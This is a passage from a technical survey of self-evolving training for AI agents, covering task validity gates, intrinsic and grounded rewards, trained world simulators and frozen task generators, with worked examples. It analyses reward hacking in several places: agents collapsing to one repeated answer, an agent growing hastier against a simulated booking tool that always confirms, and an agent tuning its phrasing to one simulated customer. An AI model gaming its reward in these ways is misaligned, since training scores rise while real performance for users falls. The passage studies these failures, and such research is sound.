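The generator stayed frozen, so this was not a full co-evolution loop. The agent's average success rate across four tool-use environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%, but the gains were uneven. Success rose from 16.2% to 44.9% in web browsing and from 2.5% to 4.2% in airline bookings. An earlier method in which the model judged its own attempts averaged only 12.9%. That method also wrote tasks without trying the tools first, so the code checks may not explain the whole difference.

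### Turning the gate off

UCSB-AI's *Survive or Collapse*, released in May 2026, tested the gate and the rewards separately. The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and code built on *Absolute Zero*. The agent had to predict the output of Python programs. The gate admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice, so invalid programs could enter when the gate was off.

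The agent's reward was either grounded, which required its answer to match the interpreter's output, or intrinsic, which required it to match the agent's own most common answer. The generator's reward could also be grounded or intrinsic. UCSB-AI ran seven of the eight possible combinations, three with the gate and four without.

The untrained model's accuracy was 0.14. All three gated runs reached between 0.67 and 0.71, and all four ungated runs fell below 0.01. In one of the gated runs, neither reward used the interpreter's output. Presumably, the agent's most common answers on programs with a definite output were correct often enough for it to learn from them.

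The ungated runs collapsed. An agent with an intrinsic reward can get the maximum score by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Once all of its rollouts on a task agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to correct a wrong answer. The training reward is high while accuracy falls.

An agent trained with a grounded reward still collapsed on Python, even though it couldn't gain by agreeing with itself. UCSB-AI attributes this to ambiguous programs, which have no single correct output. If a program returns a random number, an agent can match the recorded output only by luck. GRPO can strongly reinforce such a match. These experiments sampled 16 rollouts per task, so the only match among them would have an advantage of √15, or about +3.87.

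To test this explanation, UCSB-AI repeated the experiment with a small artificial language. The language has 15 arithmetic and comparison operators, and its expressions take two whole numbers as inputs. Every accepted expression has exactly one output, so ambiguous tasks can't occur. The results come from a separate test of the language's harder expressions.

| Agent's reward | Gate | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the small language |
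|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Grounded or intrinsic | On | 0.67–0.71 | about 0.60 |
| Grounded | Off | below 0.01 | about 0.53 |
| Intrinsic | Off | below 0.01 | below 0.53, and as low as 0.18 |

On the small language, agents with a grounded reward did not collapse even without the gate. This supports the claim that ambiguous programs caused their collapse on Python. The evidence that the gate helped them learn is weaker. The test had only 150 expressions, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance, although the fall to 0.18 is too large to be explained that way.

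In the Python experiments, when the agent had an intrinsic reward and there was no gate, a grounded generator unexpectedly sped up the collapse. Final accuracy was near zero either way, at 0.002 with a grounded generator and 0.007 with an intrinsic one. UCSB-AI argues that a grounded generator writes cleaner programs, and that the agent's answers to these start to agree with each other sooner.

The generator's incentives suggest a simpler explanation. A grounded generator gets more reward when the agent's answers differ from the interpreter's output. If the agent learns from its own most common answers, those tasks are the most likely to teach it something false. Either explanation would fit, and the evidence for the effect is a difference in speed between two runs.

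### Whether a better reward could replace the gate

UCSB-AI concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The four ungated Python runs are consistent with the second claim, but they cover a narrow range of rewards. The stated reward for the generator is 1 minus the success rate, which is highest for tasks that the agent never solves. Zhao and colleagues gave such tasks a reward of zero, but the stated formula lacks that exception.

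The guide to UCSB-AI's code lists only grounded and intrinsic modes for the generator's reward, with no target band. If the code keeps the exception from *Absolute Zero*, the test was fairer than the formula implies. Even then, the test left out the rewards designed to discourage generators from proposing impossible tasks.

A target band would probably have discouraged some ambiguous programs, but it would have rewarded others. If a program returns a random number with many decimal places, the agent will almost never match it. The stated reward gives the generator full marks for such a program, while a target band gives little or nothing. But if a program returns 0 or 1 at random, the agent will match the recorded output about half of the time, and a target band centred on 50% gives the full reward. A gate can reject both kinds of program. If it ran each program ten times instead of twice,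 it would let through only one in 512 of those that choose between 0 and 1 with equal probability.

A target band for the generator also wouldn't change the agent's reward, so an agent with an intrinsic reward could still score perfectly by repeating one answer. These arguments make UCSB-AI's claim plausible for Python, but no one has yet run the experiment that would settle it.

The claim is too broad as stated, because in the small language a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse. UCSB-AI replies that the language itself acts as the gate by ruling out ambiguous tasks. That is reasonable, but it changes the requirement from an explicit filter to tasks with definite answers and a reward that uses them. Lu and colleagues' results fit this narrower claim. Their agent always learned from preset answers, and when they removed the document check, it stopped improving but didn't collapse.

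### How many bad tasks a loop can tolerate

UCSB-AI also tried partial gates, which admitted every valid program to training and each invalid one with a fixed probability, the leak rate. Both models had intrinsic rewards in these runs. The share of training tasks that are invalid depends on how many invalid programs the generator writes as well as on the leak rate, so a 20% leak rate doesn't mean that 20% of the tasks are invalid. The last two columns of the table give this share for two assumed cases, ignoring any further selection by difficulty.

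| Leak rate | Accuracy on Python output prediction | Invalid share of admitted tasks if half of proposals are invalid | Invalid share if 80% are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.668 | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.651 | 17% | 44% |
| 40% | 0.004 | 29% | 62% |

Accuracy barely changed up to a leak rate of 20%, then fell to almost nothing at 40%. But at a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the agent's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44.

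The average score over a broader mix of tests did not reveal the collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the agent could no longer predict program outputs.

Experiments with fixed tasks suggest much more tolerance for errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 human-written programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and failures for a whole group of attempts. UCSB-AI cites this work for the finding that 15% noise does little harm. The paper's current version reports average scores within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval at 20% noise that runs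 from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise.

Training can tolerate this much noise because the average signal is weaker but still points in the right direction. Reversing all of a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times its correct value, so at 15% noise the agent still gets 70% of the correct signal on average.

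*Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this with a quantity called J, the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Noise mostly slows learning when J is positive, but the agent learns the wrong thing when J is negative. In the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, J would be 0.7 at 15% noise.

UCSB-AI applies the same formula to its gate and gets J = 0.6 at a leak rate of 40%, well above zero, yet the agent collapsed. It concludes that the loop amplifies errors, because bad tasks also change what the generator writes next. The loop may well do this, but the comparison doesn't establish it. J describes the checker that rewards the agent in the fixed-task experiment, but the filter that selects the agent's tasks in the leak experiment. The agent in the leak experiment also learned from its own most common answers, while the agent in the fixed-task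 experiment learned from mostly correct test results. Some of the difference in outcome could therefore come from the agent's reward rather than the loop. Repeating the leak experiment with a grounded agent, or training on a fixed set of partly invalid tasks with an intrinsic reward, would help separate the two effects.

The errors also differ in how long they last. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so later results could offset a misleading one. But an ambiguous program is still ambiguous each time the training program draws it from the store and gives it to the agent.

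The pattern of errors matters too. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates errors in the checker from errors in the reference answers. So a single percentage can't describe how much error is safe, even for fixed tasks.

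UCSB-AI's last leak experiment shows how uncertain the exact thresholds are. The run used a strict gate for 150 steps and had a 5% leak after that. By step 450, its accuracy had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that kept the strict gate. Yet a 5% leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. There is no obvious reason why a later leak should do more harm, so some of this difference may be variation between runs.

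### When the gate admits almost nothing

A strict gate can keep training stable but doesn't guarantee continued progress. In UCSB-AI's run with grounded rewards for both models, the agent learned quickly for about 160 steps while the generator supplied new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving at about step 440. In the strictly gated run with intrinsic rewards, under 1% of the generator's proposals entered the training data in the late stages.

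Loosening the validity check didn't help. The share of proposals admitted stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and rose only in runs that had collapsed. UCSB-AI concludes that difficulty was the bottleneck, since few of the generator's programs were at a level the agent could learn from at that point. The successful runs therefore seem to have depended on selecting tasks by difficulty as well as checking their validity.

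UCSB-AI attributes the ceiling to the generator's limited capacity to invent new problems and suggests occasionally adding outside tasks. The generator's reward may also have contributed. If the reward is highest for tasks the agent never solves, training does little to steer the generator toward tasks within the agent's reach, and a gate that checks only whether a program is valid can't correct that.

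## The case for training the simulated world as well

A gate can check a task before the agent attempts it, but it cannot check the responses the agent gets during the task. If a language model produces those responses, the agent also learns from that model's mistakes.

Training on real systems is slow, and an agent that is still learning can buy things or change accounts by accident. Some researchers therefore train a world simulator to stand in for the real system. Some of them argue that the simulator needs to keep learning from the current agent's rollouts. It learns at first from records of earlier agents, and as the current agent improves, it takes actions and reaches pages that those records don't cover.

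### Learning to predict the next response

A language model learns to simulate a tool in the same way that it learns to write text, by predicting the next token. *ObsSpec* (2026), which uses a simulator to speed up reinforcement learning, gives the loss in full. Take a real rollout with tokens z₁ to z_N, and set mᵢ to 1 for each token that the environment returned and 0 for each token that the agent wrote. The simulator's training minimizes

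```
L = −(1 / Σ mᵢ) × Σ mᵢ log q(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁)
```

where q is the probability that the simulator gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the agent tries to book a flight and the real tool returns "sold out". Treating that response as one token, a simulator that gave it a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, while one that gave it 80% has a loss of 0.22.

The agent's success rate doesn't appear in this formula. A task generator gets a reward for tasks of the right difficulty, but a simulator's training rewards only accuracy. If the flight is sold out, the right prediction is "sold out", even if that makes the task impossible. Neither the simulator nor the agent can change what counts as a correct prediction. The drawback is that this training requires observations from the real environment. *ObsSpec* trains both models on each batch of real rollouts, using the rewards to update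 the agent and the observations to update the simulator.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful simulator. A click may change only a few tokens on a web page that can run to thousands, so a simulator that copies the old page gets most of the tokens right. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes simulators that predict the whole next state from those that predict only the change. Predicting the whole state works well in text games, where the survey cites an accuracy of about 99% per step. Even at that accuracy, a 30-step rollout has only a 74% chance of containing no errors, if errors are independent.

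### Practising on imagined web pages

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebEvolver*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.3-70B as a web agent and another as a simulator. The model is far larger than most in this literature. In each round, the agent attempted 1,516 requests on live websites, and the original Llama model judged which attempts had succeeded. The researchers trained the next version of the agent on the successful attempts, and trained the simulator on the same data, rearranged so that it had to predict the web page.

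After two rounds, the agent retried the requests it had failed, using pages that the simulator wrote and taking up to seven steps per attempt. Fang and colleagues kept the attempts that Llama judged successful and added them to the real ones to train the final agent.

On 473 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, one round of training on real rollouts raised the success rate from 33.0% to 38.7%, and two more rounds added nothing. The success rate reached 42.5% with the imagined rollouts, compared with 39.0% with synthetic rollouts written without a simulator. That difference is about 17 tasks, not much more than chance could produce on a test of this size.

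This is a weak form of co-evolution. The imagined rollouts were used in training only once, at the end, so the improved agent never supplied the simulator with new data. The simulator improved between rounds, but mainly on its first prediction. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of the predicted pages, out of 100.

| Simulator | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 50.5 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 37.7 |
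| After two rounds | 72.9 | 52.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages pose little risk, because the agent has to learn which action suits a page, not what the page will contain. They add that invented content may even make the training data more varied. This argument is reasonable for an invented news headline, but less so for an invented effect of an action.

Results in *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that invented pages can do harm. *DynaWeb* fine-tunes GPT-oss-120b, an open model, on real web rollouts to make a simulator, then keeps the simulator fixed while an 8-billion-parameter agent trains by reinforcement learning. The simulator first describes what an action changes and then edits the current page to match, so its training doesn't reward copying. Each imagined rollout starts from a real page, often mid-task, and lasts up to five steps.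 A model then judges whether the agent completed the task, so both the pages and the reward can be wrong.

Ding and colleagues replaced half of the imagined rollouts with expert rollouts from real websites. The agent's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, rose from 15.8% to 31.0%. An earlier method that learned from real interaction reached 26.7%. But agents that trained only on imagined rollouts tended to do worse than the agent they started from. Using about 40% real rollouts brought most of the benefit.

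The simulator's error rates help explain why. When an action changed only part of a page, the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. But 36% of actions loaded a new page, and about 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. Together, these figures imply that roughly 6% of steps go wrong. If errors are independent, more than a quarter of five-step rollouts and nearly half of ten-step rollouts contain at least one. In the experiments, agents did best when imagined rollouts averaged four or five steps.

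Ding and colleagues also ran the method with a simulator that used the same base model but was not fine-tuned. The agent scored 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on live websites, compared with 35.4% on live websites with the trained simulator. The starting agent averaged 28.5% on those sites, so practising against the untrained simulator brought almost no gain there.

This is good evidence for training a simulator on web data, but it doesn't show that the simulator has to keep training alongside the agent. Outside the web, even the initial training may be unnecessary. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a reasoning model can produce realistic tool responses without data from the real system, if its prompt includes the tool descriptions and a sample rollout. Tool responses are usually short and follow a stated format, which makes them easier to imitate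 than web pages.

### A simulator with a growing memory

A simulator can also change without further updates to its weights. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, which fine-tunes a simulator on existing rollouts and gives it a replay buffer of past experience. The buffer starts with real rollouts and grows as the agent trains. Before each prediction, the simulator retrieves the most similar past steps and reasons about what the agent's action would do. The same model also writes variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

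The table shows success rates for an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks.

| Where the agent trained | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Simulator | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

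The figure of zero excludes the real data used to train the simulator. The amount of real data needed can be modest, since 10,000 real steps were enough for the agent to pass 50% on WebShop.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need varied and informative experience in which actions have sensible consequences, not a perfectly realistic world. Their agents learned from simulated rollouts alone, which didn't work for DynaWeb. One likely reason for the difference is that their simulator produces a short list of the relevant items on a page instead of the whole page, which leaves less to get wrong.

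Removing the replay buffer lowered the WebShop score from 63.9 to 59.2. Because this comparison removes the whole buffer, it can't isolate the effect of the buffer's growth. Growth also carries a risk, since the simulator adds its own predictions to the buffer and can later use an early mistake as an example to follow.

### Updating both models on real steps

*COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full version of this view. Its simulator supplements the real environment instead of replacing it. At each step, the agent drafts an action, the simulator predicts the result, and the agent keeps or revises the draft. The agent then acts in the real environment, and the real result trains the simulator.

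The simulator's early predictions are often wrong, so during training a filter selects whether the agent receives the prediction or the real result. The simulator also learns from a slowly updated copy of itself, which receives the real result and outputs a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a simulator should learn from the agent that uses it. They measured how well their simulator predicted the changes that actions caused, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed and invented changes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score was 44.9 after training on a fixed dataset, 76.0 after training on the agent's own steps, and 85.4 with the full method.

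The evidence that this produces a better agent is less direct. The 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 60.2% across household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks, compared with 51.5% for the best method with a fixed simulator. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 72.1% and 69.5%. The methods also differ in ways other than whether the simulator keeps learning. When Liu and colleagues froze the simulator after its initial training, its F1 score on ALFWorld dropped by more than a quarter, but they don't report the agent's success rate in that case.

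The design also gives up the main benefit of a simulator, which is that the agent can train without taking every step in the real environment. Here the agent takes all its training steps there, and the finished agent still needs an extra call to the simulator before each action.

### A booking tool that always confirms

WebEvolver's simulator could easily learn that every booking succeeds. According to the published formula, it trains on rollouts that passed the success filter, and a rollout that ends in "sold out" is less likely to pass than one that ends in a confirmed booking.

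Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to book a flight. In four careful attempts, it checks for free seats first. In the other four, hasty attempts, it books the first flight on the list, which is usually full. The careful attempts take more steps, and one fails because of an unrelated error. The next table adds up the GRPO advantages for each approach, using invented success counts.

| Tool | Careful successes | Hasty successes | Total advantage, careful | Total advantage, hasty |
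|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Always confirms | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Training with the real tool makes the agent more careful, but training with the simulated one makes it hastier, and its training reward rises while its real performance falls.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as the simulator ranking one way of acting above another when the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large enough range of behaviours. It also derives a number of steps within which the agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem. DynaWeb's five-step limit serves a similar purpose, but Ding and colleagues chose it by experiment.

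*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training an agent with a simulated customer. At a low temperature, which makes a model's output more predictable, the customer tended to respond the same way each time. The agent's reward rose faster and higher than with a more varied customer, but the agent then did worse when other models played the customer. It had apparently learned to phrase questions in ways that got helpful replies from this particular customer.

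Bookings also change the state of the environment, and language models simulate such actions badly. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models, and all of them were much less accurate when an action changed the state than when it only read from it.

Continued training can correct the booking error if the data includes the hasty agent's calls to the real tool. Those calls often return "sold out", and each wrong prediction adds a large loss. Training the simulator only on its own output, or only on successful rollouts, would do little to correct the error.

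### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to mix in real rollouts. Expert rollouts take little effort to use once someone has collected them, but experts seldom make the agent's mistakes, so their rollouts contain few examples of what happens after, for instance, a hasty booking. Fresh rollouts from the current agent do contain such examples, but collecting them requires the real access that the simulator was supposed to replace.

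Another approach is to keep the facts outside the simulator's text. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) maintains a structured record of the world. Each fact in the record must either be there from the start or be created by a tool with write permission, and every response has to agree with the record. If the record shows no free seats, the booking tool has to return an error. This is meant to stop one invented transaction from spreading through the rest of a conversation. Across 49,331 conversations, the system scored 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool results.

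However, someone has to supply the initial record, and a language model still enforces the rules by following its prompt. *OccuBench* (2026) uses a lighter version that gives the simulator a structured starting state and notes on how it changes (for example, remaining inventory falls after each booking), but the simulator must track later changes from the conversation alone.

Code gives a firmer guarantee of consistency. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a language model studies recorded calls to real tools and writes Python programs that imitate them, including their error messages. The programs save changes between calls, so a line that subtracts one seat per booking does so every time. But a program can reproduce only behaviour its author knew about, and writing one that simulates the open web is hardly possible.

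If a simulator only advises the agent, the system can withhold some of its predictions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, found that agents chose worse actions with unreliable predictions than with none. Their system withholds any prediction to which the simulator assigns a low probability. It corrects the simulator without changing its weights, by storing real outcomes and written rules drawn from its mistakes. The probability filter would not catch the booking tool's errors, though, because that simulator assigns a high probability to every booking succeeding.

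### Executable worlds that change with the agent

When the tools already run as software, their responses are correct, and a developer can adapt something other than the tools. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tools, tasks and rewards alone and changes only the guidance the agent sees during training. In one example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook. The agent guesses the airport codes, gets an error that no route is available, and gives up. An ordinary reward of zero does not indicate that the codes were the problem.

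After each rollout, fixed rules label every turn with what went wrong, such as a missing tool call or a wrong final state in the database. The most common failures determine which hints appear in the next round. The hints restate the tools' constraints or explain how to recover from a type of error, without giving the answer. The labels also affect each rollout's weight in the GRPO update, which is higher for failures with a clear fix. In one task, the trained agent looked up the airport codes and found the price without any hints.

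Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL V3, a tool-calling benchmark, and tested it on 400 others with the hints removed. Accuracy was 14.00% before training, 30.75% after ordinary GRPO and 40.25% after SEAL. They also tested the two changes separately.

| Hints | All rollouts count equally | Weights depend on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.75 | 35.50 |
| Chosen from recent failures | 34.50 | 40.25 |

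Fixed hints account for 4 of the 9.5 points gained over ordinary GRPO. Choosing hints from recent failures helped only in combination with the new weights. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 400 test tasks each has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the benefit of the combination is uncertain. The gain over ordinary GRPO is more certain, because a 3-billion-parameter model and a specialized 8-billion-parameter model also improved, by 4.75 and 8.25 points. SEAL adds only about 7% to the time per training step, but its rules require a reference result for each task to compare with the agent's.

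In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.2 to write environments as Python programs and policies as programs that act in them, without changing any model's weights. The environments are mazes, obstacle courses and city streets for a simulated car.

In each round, GPT-5.2 writes several new policies for the latest environment, and the best one joins a collection. Sygkounas and colleagues then run every policy in every environment so far and compute the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate, known as a Nash equilibrium. Next, GPT-5.2 writes several new environments, and the one in which this mixture does worst becomes the environment for the next round. The game is zero-sum because any success for the policies counts as a loss for the environment.

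The mixture of policies is meant to prevent forgetting. Suppose an old policy solves an old maze 90% of the time and a new maze 20% of the time, while a new policy solves them 30% and 80% of the time. Choosing the old policy with a probability of 42%, and the new one otherwise, gives a success rate of about 55% in both mazes. In a town where the driving policies had not been trained, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone. On three standard maze tests, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time.

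The target here is difficulty rather than accuracy, so the environment writer could meet it with environments that nobody can solve. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this with hand-written functions that keep each environment solvable. Such functions are manageable to write for a maze, where a program can search for a path to the goal, but much harder for a customer-service task with a written policy and a customer who may change their mind.

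## The case for leaving the task generator untrained

In *COvolve*, GPT-5.2 wrote harder and harder environments without any change to its weights. Other researchers leave the task generator frozen too, arguing that there are simpler ways to match tasks to the agent's progress. A program can select the generated tasks that suit the current agent, a model can edit tasks that have become too easy, or a developer can put the agent's recent failures into the generator's prompt. Training a second model takes more computing time and can destabilize the training loop. It also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out many of the strongest commercial models.

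### Sampling the tasks a trained generator would write

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (DEO), put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose a developer trains a generator to earn a reward r(x) for each task x, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The training maximizes

```
average reward under q − β × KL(q, p0)
```

where p0 gives the probability of each task under the original generator and q gives it under the trained one. KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p0, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible q has a known form:

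```
q(x) = p0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z
```

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for any other distribution equals β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from this q, so no other distribution can do as well. The table gives a worked example with three tasks and β = 0.5.

| Task | p0 | Reward | exp(r/β) | p0 × exp(r/β) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
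| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.53. With β = 0.1, the value that Deng and colleagues use, task C would have 98% of the probability.

Training a generator is one way to approach q. Deng and colleagues instead try to sample from q directly, using a frozen generator and an approximate version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. This algorithm compares two tasks at a time, so it never needs Z, which nobody could compute for every task a language model might write. Each round has five steps:

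1. The frozen generator writes 2,000 mathematics problems.
2. The agent answers each problem nine times. The problem's score is the R-Zero reward, which is highest when about half of the answers agree, minus a penalty for repetition.
3. The generator rewrites a problem, for example by adding a condition or changing what it asks for, and the agent answers the new version nine times.
4. The new version replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. If its score is lower by Δ, it replaces the old one with probability exp(−Δ/β).
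5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has tried five rewrites of every problem.

Ignoring repetition, the smallest possible drop in score with nine answers is 0.22, and the program accepts such a drop 11% of the time. One successful rewrite turned a routine remainder calculation into a search for the smallest exponent with a certain property, and the score rose from 0 to 0.89.

GRPO then updates only the agent's weights, using the problems where three to seven of the nine answers matched and taking the most common answer as the label.

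Sampling exactly from q would need one more factor in step 4, which depends on how likely the generator is to write each version and to turn one into the other. Deng and colleagues leave it out because they can't compute it, so the procedure is closer to a search for high-scoring problems, starting from the generator's own output, than to exact sampling.

On the same hardware, DEO took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero, which trains its generator. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

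| Agent | Before training | DEO without rewriting | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| 4 billion | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| 8 billion | 44.1 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

DEO's saving in time is better established than its lead in accuracy. Two of the seven benchmarks are contests with only 30 problems each, so a single problem moves the average by almost half a point, which is two-thirds of DEO's lead over R-Zero at 8 billion parameters. On a separate set of 2,000 problems, all three methods scored within 0.8 points of one another at every model size. However, R-Zero used larger pools of problems in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter runs, which may explain some of its extra time there.

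Rewriting raised the share of problems in the target band from 51% to 69% in the 4-billion run. This overstates the effect, because the same nine answers were used both to select the problems and to measure them. The agent hardly needed the extra problems, since each round trained on 960 (15 batches of 64) and the pool without rewriting already supplied 964 on average. So any benefit from rewriting must have come from better problems rather than more of them.

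A frozen generator can also be a model whose weights the developer can't change. When Deng and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter generator with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent's average score rose from 47.6 to 49.6. Nearly all of that gain came from four more correct answers on one 30-problem contest, so the result is stronger evidence that the swap is possible than that it helps.

Deng and colleagues have so far tested the method only on mathematics without tools. Because it uses majority-vote labels, the agent can learn its own most common mistake, a risk the method shares with R-Zero and *Agent0*. Their theoretical guarantee, for an idealized version of DEO, is that the agent's individual answers move towards its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

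### When useful tasks are rare

About half of the unedited problems in DEO were already at a suitable difficulty, which makes reweighting easy. Suppose instead that one task in 10,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. With β = 0.1, the formula gives the rare tasks 69% of the probability. But a pool of 2,000 tasks has only an 18% chance of containing one of them, and reweighting can't add tasks missing from the pool. To collect 1,000 such tasks, the generator would have to write about 10 million, and the agent would have to attempt them all.

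Good tasks can be rare. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 existing training environments for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer, and kept only 127, or 0.27%. Each environment they kept had a working reference solution, passed a quality review, and was hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts. Many of the rejected environments were probably broken rather than too easy, so 0.27% isn't the rate at which any one generator writes useful tasks. But it does suggest that generating more tasks can be a poor way to find useful ones.

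Editing can produce tasks that the generator would almost never write in one go. The AI company Prime Intellect reports that building a hard task in steps from a trivial one is substantially easier than writing it all at once. Its system extends the instructions, database and tools at each step, through five levels of difficulty.

Editing guided by a score still needs the intermediate versions of a task to score a little better than the original. If they all score 0, DEO accepts every rewrite and the tasks change at random. A trained generator has the same problem at first, because reinforcement learning can't reward a task that the generator never writes. But once the generator finds a useful kind of task, its weights retain the change, whereas DEO starts each round with a fresh pool from the original generator.

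### Raising difficulty without the agent's rollouts

Fan and colleagues edit environments without using the agent's results at all. They object that a generator guided by an agent's failures learns only about situations that the starting tasks contain and the agent happens to reach. As the agent improves, it also fails less often and so supplies less guidance. They therefore define difficulty without reference to any particular agent:

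```
D = sum over steps of [ −log P(situation) − log P(skill | situation) ]
```

The probabilities describe how common each situation is among tasks of that type, and how often it calls for a given skill. Suppose each situation has a probability of 1/2 and each skill 1/4. With base-2 logarithms, each step adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the difficulty, so a three-step task has a difficulty of 9. Adding a fourth such step would raise the difficulty to 12, as would replacing one of the original three skills with one of probability 1/32.

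In practice, the formula mainly gives three directions for editing an environment: a longer task, a less familiar situation or a rarer skill. A language model lists the environment's situations and skills, changes the list in one direction and plans the edit. After a second model approves the plan, a third carries it out. The new version must pass a quality review, its reference solution must work, and an empty solution must fail. If one direction doesn't produce an acceptable version, the system tries another.

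Fan and colleagues started with 500 environments and produced chains of up to 15 versions. A single edit lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate by 7.1 percentage points if the edit lengthened the task, 4.7 if it changed the situation and 4.0 if it changed the skill. By the end of the chains, all three strong models they tested had a success rate of zero.

An agent would learn nothing from the last versions if it saw them too early, so a scheduler starts with the earliest version and moves on only when more than six of the agent's eight attempts succeed. The agent's results determine when it sees each version, but they don't influence what the generator writes.

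Fan and colleagues trained agents with 27 and 35 billion parameters, much larger than most in this literature. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, these agents scored 71.5% and 64.9%, compared with 62.9% and 55.1% for a co-evolution method that wrote new environments from the agent's failures after every 50 training steps. Each figure is the best score from a run tested every ten steps, so the results for all methods are somewhat inflated.

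The co-evolution method also used Claude Opus 5 as a fixed generator, so the comparison tests whether the agent's failures are a good guide for writing tasks, not whether the generator should be trained. The result favours editing in general directions, but it doesn't fully support the objection to failure-driven tasks. An agent needs to practise the things it is peculiarly weak at, even though those weaknesses may be a poor measure of how hard a task is in general.

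### Tasks built from the agent's failures

In *SENTINEL*, Wang and colleagues never update the weights of Kimi-K3, the model that writes the tasks and plays the customer. The tasks still depend on how the agent has performed, because Kimi-K3 builds most new ones from the agent's recent rollouts.

| Agent's results | What Kimi-K3 writes |
|---|---|
| All eight attempts at a task succeed | A harder variant that tests the same rule |
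| Two groups of eight attempts contain no success | An easier variant with only the step where the agent fails |
| Some attempts succeed and some fail | New tasks that invite the same mistake |
| No training task covers a company rule | A task that tests that rule |

A program assigns more of the task-writing jobs to the kinds of task that have recently produced a mix of successes and failures. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) does something similar for terminal agents, using the results on each starting environment to choose a harder, easier or different one.

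To write a *SENTINEL* task, Kimi-K3 finds and quotes the rules in the company's policy that decide the case. It then invents a customer and their records, and writes the tool calls a correct agent would make. A program runs those calls on the real tools, and a separate review checks the task against the full policy. In the first 45 steps of one run, 97 of 114 attempts to write a task passed.

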